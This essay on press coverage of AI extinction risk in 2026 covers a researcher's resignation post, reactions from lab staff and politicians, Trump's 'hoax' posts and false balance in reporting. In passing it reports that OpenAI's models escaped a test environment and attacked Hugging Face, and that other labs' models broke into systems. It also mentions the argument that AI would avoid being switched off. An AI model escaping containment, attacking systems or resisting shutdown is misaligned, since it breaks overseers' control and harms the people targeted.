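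Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted his reply less than eight hours after the *Journal*'s story appeared.

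Hubinger's reply made the story much bigger. Amrith Ramkumar, the *Journal* reporter who had interviewed Coxon, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that people at Anthropic could have distanced themselves from Coxon. Instead, several supported him. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026).

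On Wednesday 9 September the story reached the general news media. The Associated Press and Agence France-Presse sent reports to outlets around the world, and Coxon gave interviews to Fox News and CNN. Geoffrey Hinton discussed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Someone created a Wikipedia article about Coxon, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

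The first explainers appeared the same day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) introduced readers to "p(doom)", researchers' term for their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. On Friday, Agence France-Presse distributed an explainer, which Digital Journal ran as *Doomsday tech* (2026), subtitled "could AI really kill us all?"

Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg calls the response bipartisan, but 19 of the 22 governors and members of Congress who answered Coxon's post with calls for regulation were Democrats, according to a count quoted by The Daily Wire. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed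 his bill to ban superintelligence before the wave began.

By the following Monday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all urged a slowdown in AI development, and shares in AI companies had fallen. On 19 September the media programme On the Media discussed the coverage itself in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). On 24 September the technology writer Karl Bode said the "tail end of the news cycle" included another Coxon interview on Fox News. Magazine essays followed in October.

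By these dates, the wave lasted a little over two weeks. The estimate is rough because nobody seems to have published a count of articles or searches for September. The story spread widely and lasted long enough to qualify as a media storm in Hardy's sense, but without a count, its share of the news is unknown.

Reporters used views to measure the reach of Coxon's post, though not always carefully. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Others gave similar figures for views, which can exceed the number of people because one person can view a post several times. By Thursday afternoon the count had passed 150 million views.

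View counts are still useful for comparing resignation posts. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Coxon's post therefore had roughly 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's, although all three men said much the same thing.

### Did a release cause the wave?

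OpenAI had launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra, about a week before Coxon resigned. If the launch had caused the wave, we would expect reporters to have treated Astra as a reason for the alarm. Huamani's report, the PBS interview and the Axios explainer don't mention it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) mentions it only as an example of continued enthusiasm, quoting Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who responded that "AGI has arrived". (The newspaper explains AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI more capable than humans.) Releases are so frequent that the timing could easily be a coincidence.

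The two events may also have shared a cause. During the summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks it very likely that OpenAI delayed its latest models to deal with the problem. The incident had prepared the public for Coxon's warning, and if Lambert is right, it also moved the launch closer to that warning.

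All five possible links between releases and coverage of danger apply to some part of this episode, even though a release didn't trigger it.

The resignation gave journalists a timely reason to cover a subject that was years old, and it worked at least as well as a product launch. This supports the idea that launches have no special power over coverage. But Leike and Sharma also gave journalists a timely reason to cover the subject, with much smaller results, so timeliness can't be the whole explanation.

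People's experience of chatbots explains the least, though they had felt the industry's side effects. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon benefited from a backlash against data centres, which people blamed for higher electricity bills. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. But the timing fits this argument poorly, because public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and Sharma's resignation that February had little effect. Much changed between February and September, and because only one of several similar warnings was a big success, almost any of those changes could be the reason.

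There is a stronger case that the coverage responded to real evidence. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, and Meta had a similar incident. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* quotes Coxon telling *Wired* that his success was "basically a question of timing", with the escapes as his example. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the break-ins and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics have since dried the ground out.

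However, the evidence had been public for weeks. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing AI development. The signatories were more senior than Coxon and could point to the same escape by OpenAI's models, but their letter did not set off as much coverage. The new evidence helps explain why people were ready to listen in September, but not why they started on the 8th.

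Coxon chose that date and arranged the *Journal* exclusive before posting. On the same day Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a group that forecasts AI's development, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. A researcher quoted by *The Daily Wire* said that officers of three organisations that campaign for restrictions on AI shared Coxon's post within fifteen minutes. All three organisations had received money through a fund that advises an Anthropic investor, and *The Daily Wire* concludes that the episode was an "op" by people tied to the company.

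That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with a third party, and people who campaign on the same subject often share donors. Lambert suspects that Coxon told sympathetic groups in advance, but considers this normal and calls it "opportunistic media coordination". He thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. Campaigners often plan publicity and usually get little, so planning can explain the busy first hour better than the two weeks that followed.

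Copying probably explains much of the coverage in those two weeks. Outlets from San Francisco to Seoul ran the same agency reports, and Huamani's report relied on the posts because neither Coxon nor the companies had replied to requests for comment. Lichtenberg suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Small accidents, such as who shares a post first, can also start a cascade, which might be why Coxon's post spread and Sharma's didn't. This explanation is hard to test because an accident can be found behind almost any success.

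The most likely explanation is that the summer's incidents had made editors and readers receptive, and the resignation then gave them a story with a person in it. Hubinger's confirmation came while reporters were still deciding how seriously to take Coxon, the stage at which Hardy's editors said they watched their rivals most closely. Better models contributed by making the break-ins possible, but Astra's launch seems to have contributed little to the coverage.

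### What three reports asked

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) is based on an interview with Coxon. PBS News Hour interviewed Ramkumar about Coxon. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) is a commentary on Coxon's post. The table shows what information each piece gives on five obvious questions, with a dash where it gives none.

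| Question | Axios | PBS News Hour | Forlini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Coxon stand to gain? | He gave up Anthropic shares but still has OpenAI shares | He has left, so he has nothing obvious to gain | He gave up Anthropic shares |
| What misconduct did he see? | He has not seen Anthropic compromise safety | He thinks no company can build this technology safely | He gives no examples |
| How could AI kill everyone? | – | Models might train themselves and learn to reject human commands | – |
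| What should be done? | – | Countries should coordinate a slowdown | He doesn't tell the public what to do |
| Why more than 10%? | – | – | – |

Axios reported the most useful new facts. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he would not gain from them if the company's valuation rose. His OpenAI shares are a reason for some caution, because a warning that makes AI sound powerful could raise their value. Ramkumar did not mention them when he told PBS viewers that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". Coxon also told *Wired* that he might write independent commentary on AI, and fame helps with that.

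Coxon's admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety matters even more. It seems to contradict his post, which said neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc reconciles the two by suggesting that Coxon thought the safety work was genuine but inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. On that reading, Coxon was objecting to the race as a whole, which the word "whistleblower" in Axios' headline doesn't convey. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, quoted by Forlini, observed that Coxon revealed no private information about either company's practices.

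PBS News Hour did the most to explain the danger. Host Geoff Bennett asked whether the warning was about a chain of events involving much more capable future systems, and Ramkumar described one. Bennett also raised the suspicion that AI companies issue warnings to shape regulation in their favour. However, he was asking a fellow journalist, who could explain Coxon's views but couldn't defend them.

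Forlini asked for emails, examples and a remedy. Her complaint about the missing examples is fair, but her complaint about the missing remedy is only partly right. Coxon did offer a policy proposal when he wrote in his post that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but he did not say who would impose the ban or how they would enforce it.

None of the three reports contains an explanation of how Hubinger arrived at his figure. A reporter could have asked him which events he was adding up, what would make him lower the number, and whether colleagues with the same information gave a similar one.

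### Probabilities without evidence

Press critics made this gap one of their main complaints. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" that software was about to kill everyone. In France, Prévost (2026) called the coverage a journalistic failure in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all") and listed extinction probabilities among the elements of a week of media panic. Linehan (2026) complained in an *Irish Times* media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

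Reporters' handling of the numbers supports the critics. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, but a key-facts box in The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributed it to Anthropic. On PBS, Ramkumar paraphrased it as what "we think", and Bennett then attributed a figure of roughly 10% to Coxon.

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% also changed meaning from one article to another. Lichtenberg applied it to an AI-driven catastrophe, and Axios applied it to human extinction. The writer Andrew Doyle said it covered thirty years, three times as long as the period in Hubinger's estimate. Readers who saw Hinton's and Hubinger's figures together could easily think they were estimates of the same thing.

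Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. PBS News Hour, The Philadelphia Inquirer and Axios left this out of their reports on the warning.

Bode's claim of "zero evidence" is still too strong. Models had broken into real systems, and OpenAI had failed to notice at the time that its own had done so. Capabilities were also improving fast. These facts support concern about losing control of AI, though they don't justify any particular probability of extinction.

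Lambert accepts that the incidents happened but still considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He argues that people remain a bottleneck in building models, so AI that helps with research won't necessarily lead to explosive self-improvement. He takes disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure more seriously. His view got little space in coverage that presented AI risk as either extinction or hype.

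Bode also overstates what the press reported. He writes that the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness, but the AP, Axios and PBS reports contain no such claim. They are about systems that might become too capable to control, whether or not those systems are conscious.

### Deference to insiders

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, Ball found "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from. He thought journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best. His example is *Newsnight*, where the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

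Job descriptions varied with the story a writer wanted to tell. Hubinger was a "serving executive" to Stanciuc and one of Anthropic's "top scientists" to Ramkumar, while Ball counted him and Coxon among the "foot soldiers". Bode stressed that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. That figure is accurate and relevant, but it omits his much longer time at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-4o, a major model. According to The Daily Wire, the *Journal* didn't mention how new Coxon was at Anthropic until its tenth paragraph.

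Defenders of the coverage reply that a warning from someone who gives up a job at a leading company is news. Forlini, despite her criticism, wrote that "we need to hear from credible voices on the inside". This defence is strongest for Coxon's main claim, that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, because a colleague's public agreement is good evidence of what colleagues believe. Lambert, who rejects their forecast, confirms that a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, though he isn't sure it is a majority.

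The same testimony is much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Lambert says that people at these companies, Anthropic especially, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. To separate the two claims, reporters could have asked insiders what they and their colleagues believe, and asked outside researchers whether the reasons for those beliefs are any good.

Ball goes further and argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. But he traces the warnings to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Since neither sells chatbots, his own examples count against his argument.

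### Present harms and earlier neglect

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is convenient for tech executives whether or not they believe it, because it draws attention away from data centres, military uses of AI and other harms their companies are responsible for now. She also finds the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

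Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that extinction headlines don't make individual readers care less about present harms, but Lennard's complaint is about news space and political attention. The evidence from September on that complaint is mixed. Reports on Coxon's resignation scrutinised his four months at Anthropic more than any data centre, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's report also covered electricity bills, jobs and the strain on local resources. If Lichtenberg is right about the backlash, anger over present harms helped the extinction story spread, so the two subjects were not simply competing. A count of data-centre stories before, during and after the wave would show whether they lost space.

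The press had also arguably given extinction too little attention before. Doyle thought the biggest surprise was "how few people were already aware" of warnings that experts had given for years. Axios attributed the online panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which ended in October 2024, existential risk appeared in just under 3% of the AI articles they had downloaded. Given that leading scientists put the risk at 10% or more, the sudden surge may partly have made up for this earlier lack of coverage.

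Whether 3% was too little depends on how likely extinction is, and counting articles doesn't measure that. YouGov's polls since 2023 show that the fear was not new to the public. But many people may not have known that some of those inside the companies were also worried and had kept building AI anyway.

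## How dismissals of AI danger are reported

On 14 September 2026, during the wave that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, Donald Trump called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Scientists and investors had been dismissing that danger for at least a decade, though they didn't all mean the same thing.

### Four kinds of dismissal

Some people think the danger is impossible. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that a machine isn't alive and so wants nothing. A reporter could ask him whether software needs wants to do harm. OpenAI's models, which aren't alive, left their test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. That doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, but it weakens this reason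 for thinking it can't.

Others think the danger is remote. In March 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an Nvidia conference that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He granted that killer robots might exist in the far future. A claim that a danger is remote depends on when it was made, so a journalist who quotes the Mars line today should say that it is more than ten years old.

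A third group says that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models replied to the pause letter, writing that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. Many researchers and activists in AI ethics share this view, according to *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025). In their experiments, however, Hoes and Gilardi found no lasting sign of such distraction in individual readers. The argument is about priorities, so someone could accept it and still think extinction possible.

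Finally, some say people invented or exaggerated the danger for gain. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and use. Geoffrey Hinton replied on X that his own case didn't fit that explanation, because he had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

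Ng made different claims in his two remarks, eight years apart, so readers learn little from a report that an expert "dismissed" the risk. Ng and Trump both doubted the warnings, but they contradicted each other about what regulation would do to the companies. Ng thought companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from competitors, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

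### Three reports of Trump's remark

Trump posted six times about the subject that Monday on Truth Social, his social media site. He wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) is a report by the Associated Press (AP). RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) comes from Agence France-Presse (AFP). Basu analysed the posts for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). The table compares the three.

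| | AP | AFP | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's words in the headline | "Hoax" and "SICK conspiracy" | "I am the hoax buster" | "I am the Hoax Buster" |
| First evidence of danger | Third paragraph: recent hacks by AI agents | Tenth paragraph: the escape of OpenAI's models | None |
| Whose worries it quotes | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI | A Chinese minister, a UN official, a New Yorker | Nobody's |
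| Trump's interests | AI has become a political liability | Data centres are an issue in the midterm elections | He sees the AI boom as his own |

AP gave the evidence earliest. It reported in its first three paragraphs that executives had asked for more oversight and that a series of hacks had made AI controversial. It first quoted Amodei in the tenth paragraph. Trump was answering warnings that Amodei and Altman had written over the weekend, so their warnings were not responses to the word "hoax".

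AFP instead gave readers a reason to doubt the speaker. Its third paragraph points out that Trump had dismissed climate change "in the face of scientific evidence". This is relevant because Trump himself compared AI to climate change, but being wrong about the climate doesn't make him wrong about AI. Near the end, AFP wrote that "others urged a broader perspective" and quoted a consultant from Memphis, who hoped AI would be "another obstacle or blessing". He and the New Yorker express opposite public moods, whereas a researcher could have told readers whether the fear had a basis.

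Basu covered the posts as a political story, explaining how Trump added AI to a list of supposed hoaxes that already included the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the alarm, and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested it was a coordinated "psyop". Basu offered no evidence for or against these claims. He described Sacks as an adviser and podcaster but did not mention that Sacks is also a technology investor.

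AP was similarly incomplete about Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump by telephone that the alarm was excessive. It identified Huang as the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and explained a few paragraphs later that slower AI expansion could reduce demand for advanced chips, but it did not connect the two facts.

Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Reporters could have asked what the president is guarding against if the danger is a hoax. AP reported all of these remarks but didn't point out the conflict between them.

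### Headlines on the same posts

Many people see only the headline. Eleven headlines on Trump's posts from 14 and 15 September all contain the word "hoax" or "conspiracy". They came from a search and are not a representative sample, but they show how much the treatment of one remark could vary.

*‘Deviants’ foul play’* (Kovacs, 2026), on the conservative site WorldNetDaily, adopted Trump's claim, announcing that he "shatters" apocalyptic fears. The headline of *Trump: ‘Sick Conspiracy’ Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (Weiss, 2026), on the conservative site RedState, attributed the claim to Trump and mentioned no opposing view. *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* (Walker, 2026) sided against him by calling the concerns "legitimate". *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (Ewall-Wice, 2026), in The Daily Beast, mocked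 the president, and a line below the headline mentioned experts sounding the alarm.

Some editors included the disagreement without judging it. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) added that Europe and China were worried, and Salon's *Hoax* (2026) mentioned bipartisan calls for regulation. Salon also opened with the executives' warnings, so readers saw the claim Trump was denying before they saw his denial.

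None of the eleven headlines contained any evidence about the danger. A dozen words leave little room for it, but a phrase such as "after AI models hack company" would have fit.

A local editor's headline can change which danger the president seems to be dismissing. Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026) opens with the same sentence about "rogue artificial intelligence" as the AP report, but its headline mentions only data centres. Someone who read only the headline would think that Trump had rejected complaints about electricity bills and water use, and would not learn that he had said anything about extinction.

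### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Reporters had several chances to return to the claim, because Trump kept talking about it. Stan (2026), writing for the technology site The Next Web, had already checked some of the supporting details in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Trump wrote that China's president had "just announced" that China would not stand in the way of AI, and Stan noted that Trump didn't say where the announcement was made.

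On 19 September Trump called the campaign against AI a hoax by the Democrats. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, checked that claim against a *New York Times* and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters. It found that 61% opposed building data centres to power AI, as did 47% of Republicans, so opposition was not confined to Democrats. Checking the claim against a poll is better than quoting a rival politician, because readers can see what would have made the claim true. But the poll measured opposition to data centres, and a reader who saw only that "the hoax claim fails" might wrongly take it as evidence about whether AI could destroy humanity.

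Two days later Trump dismissed the warnings again. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) paraphrased him as insisting that robots would not attack people "any time soon". The week before, he had told a technology conference that robots "will not be taking over". The paraphrase makes the danger remote rather than impossible, and it's unclear whether Trump or the reporter made the change.

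In the same posts of 19 September, Trump also promised an "AI Force". The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

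Reuters put "Trump says AI risks can be managed" in its headline, while Bloomberg put "Trump warns against robust regulations" in its own. The first could suggest to readers that he was softening and the second that he was holding firm, and his November remarks support both readings. He no longer treated the risk as imaginary, since he said it could be managed, but he still opposed strong rules. No one seems to have counted how many of the outlets that put "hoax" in a headline in September gave the November remarks as much space, or reminded readers of his earlier ones.

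### A scientist's dismissal

Yann LeCun's dismissal of AI danger is harder to report than Trump's, because he has technical reasons for it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn that AI could cause human extinction. When *The Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and he called the idea "complete B.S."

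The *Journal*'s headline was about LeCun's belief that AI is dumber than a cat. The technology site TechCrunch summarised the interview the same weekend and put "complete B.S." in its headline. The cat comparison is closer to LeCun's argument. He thinks language models lack lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and won't lead to human-level intelligence without a different approach. That argument is about how far away the danger is and which technology might bring it, while "complete B.S." sounds like a claim that there is no danger at all.

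TechCrunch included LeCun's reasons, whereas Trump's posts gave none to report. But the article included no reply from a researcher who disagreed, although two of the most famous had shared his prize. It also named his employer, Meta, without explaining why that mattered. Meta was giving away its models at the time, and that summer it had opposed a Californian safety bill that could have made releasing them riskier. LeCun had held similar views for years and may well have held them even if he had not worked for Meta. Readers could still have used this information to assess his claims, just as they could use the fact that Coxon kept his OpenAI shares.

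A reporter who quotes the interview now should also check the reasons given in it against later events. In 2026, OpenAI's models coordinated an attack on another company, which is hard to do without some ability to plan.

### False balance and the climate

Critics of the press often compare reporting on AI with earlier reporting on climate change. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one. The standard study is Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004). The Boykoffs took a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and classified how the news reports among them treated the human contribution to warming.

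About 53% of the reports gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Another 35% gave both views but stressed the human contribution. Around 6% stressed the doubts, and 6% presented only the human contribution. Climate scientists overwhelmingly accepted that people were contributing, so reporters who followed the usual rule of quoting both sides gave readers a mistaken idea of what scientists thought. In a follow-up published in 2007, Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 American newspapers no longer diverged significantly from the scientific consensus.

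For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

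These answers show real disagreement, and the right balance for a story depends on which question it asks:

- If the question is whether AI will probably wipe out humanity, most researchers would say no, and an article that quotes one believer and one doubter overstates the support for yes.
- If the question is whether the chance is at least 10%, researchers are close to evenly split, and equal space is accurate.
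- If the question is whether the danger is a hoax, equal space is false balance, because at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or higher.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 15% of the people invited took part. One version of the question asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. That is narrower than extinction caused by AI in any way, so its probability should be no higher, but the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind. The answers also predate the break-ins of 2026 and much of the recent progress in AI, so researchers might answer differently today.

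Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This argument is central to the case for extinction risk. But some experts may not have learned the term because they find the case unconvincing, and others may know the argument by another name.

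Coverage of a survey can also mislead if the headline makes a claim about something the survey did not ask. In September 2016 *MIT Technology Review* published an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni had asked fellows of an AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 can still be very worried about it, but Etzioni had not asked whether it would be dangerous. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out this omission in the same magazine some weeks later.

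An expert majority on AI deserves less deference than one on climate change. Climate scientists could measure warming and test explanations of it, so their agreement reflected a large body of data. Nobody has observed a superintelligent machine, and a researcher who puts the risk at 5% or 20% is making a judgement about something without precedent. The idea of false balance applies best to factual questions within the AI debate, such as whether models have broken out of test environments or whether anyone without shares in an AI company believes the warnings. A reporter who treats those as matters of opinion repeats the mistake made in climate coverage.

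### Too much room for sceptics, or too little?

People who fear extinction from AI complain that the press gives sceptics too much weight, and the coverage of Trump's posts partly supports their complaint. A president's opinion is news whether or not it's true, but newsrooms could still tell readers early on what the evidence is. Axios reported the posts as news about the president without doing this.

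Sceptics complain that alarming stories leave them out. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected in 2023 to the pause letter's favourable coverage. Nathan Lambert's doubts about extinction got little space in September 2026. Newsrooms can also weaken critics by how they label them, as Barakat found at *The New York Times*.

Both complaints may be right, because they concern different sceptics. The doubters in AP's 14 September article were a politician and a chip seller. A believer would see two powerful deniers there, and a sceptic would find no argument for scepticism. Readers could reasonably have concluded that only people with something to lose doubted the warnings, which is unfair to researchers who doubt them for technical reasons.

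In an informal survey of British newspaper articles on existential risk, Nerlich found the same few names recurring, above all the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, from 2015, Elon Musk. Nerlich calls the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt "a lone voice" in the increasingly alarmist debate of 2015. But Shadbolt also saw a danger, and disagreed about how it would arise. He told *The Guardian* that simple programs used on a large scale could themselves become an existential risk, as the Ebola virus does harm without any intelligence.

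Rees, one of the most quoted men in the debate, is just as hard to classify. In 2022 he said that we were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence. In June 2023 *The Independent* reported his view that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not wipe out humanity. A researcher who sorted people into believers and sceptics would have to put him in both groups.

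News articles can also report doubt without attributing it to anyone. In 2017 *The Guardian* reported Musk's warnings about AI, then added that its destructive potential was "also thought" to be distant, without saying who thought so or why. A study that counts quotations would miss this dismissal. Nerlich's search for "existential risk" could also miss writers who think the idea is nonsense and never use the term.

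Horváthová's dissertation is a more systematic study of British newspaper articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Horváthová asks who promotes the idea of AI as an existential risk and whose views are missing, using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language reflects and maintains power. Horváthová grouped the articles by theme, then added texts to the analysis until new ones produced no new ideas. This works well for finding the range of voices but can't show how common each one is, because articles that repeat a voice already found, such as a tenth one quoting Musk, are left out. Horváthová also counts autonomous weapons as part of the subject, and is open about being sceptical of corporate power and the media's independence.

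Horváthová cites Roe and Perkins (2023), who counted British headlines about AI from almost the same months and found that "impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines, or 37% of the total. That suggests alarm was easy to find, but an article with a headline about danger can still quote many people who doubt it.

No study seems to have counted how often stories about extinction quote sceptics and believers, so the evidence on both complaints is a handful of cases. A useful count would record which of the four kinds of dismissal each article contains, whether it includes the speaker's reasons, and how far down those reasons appear. It would also count politicians and executives separately from researchers, because grouping Trump with LeCun would make sceptics look well represented in articles that contain none of their arguments.
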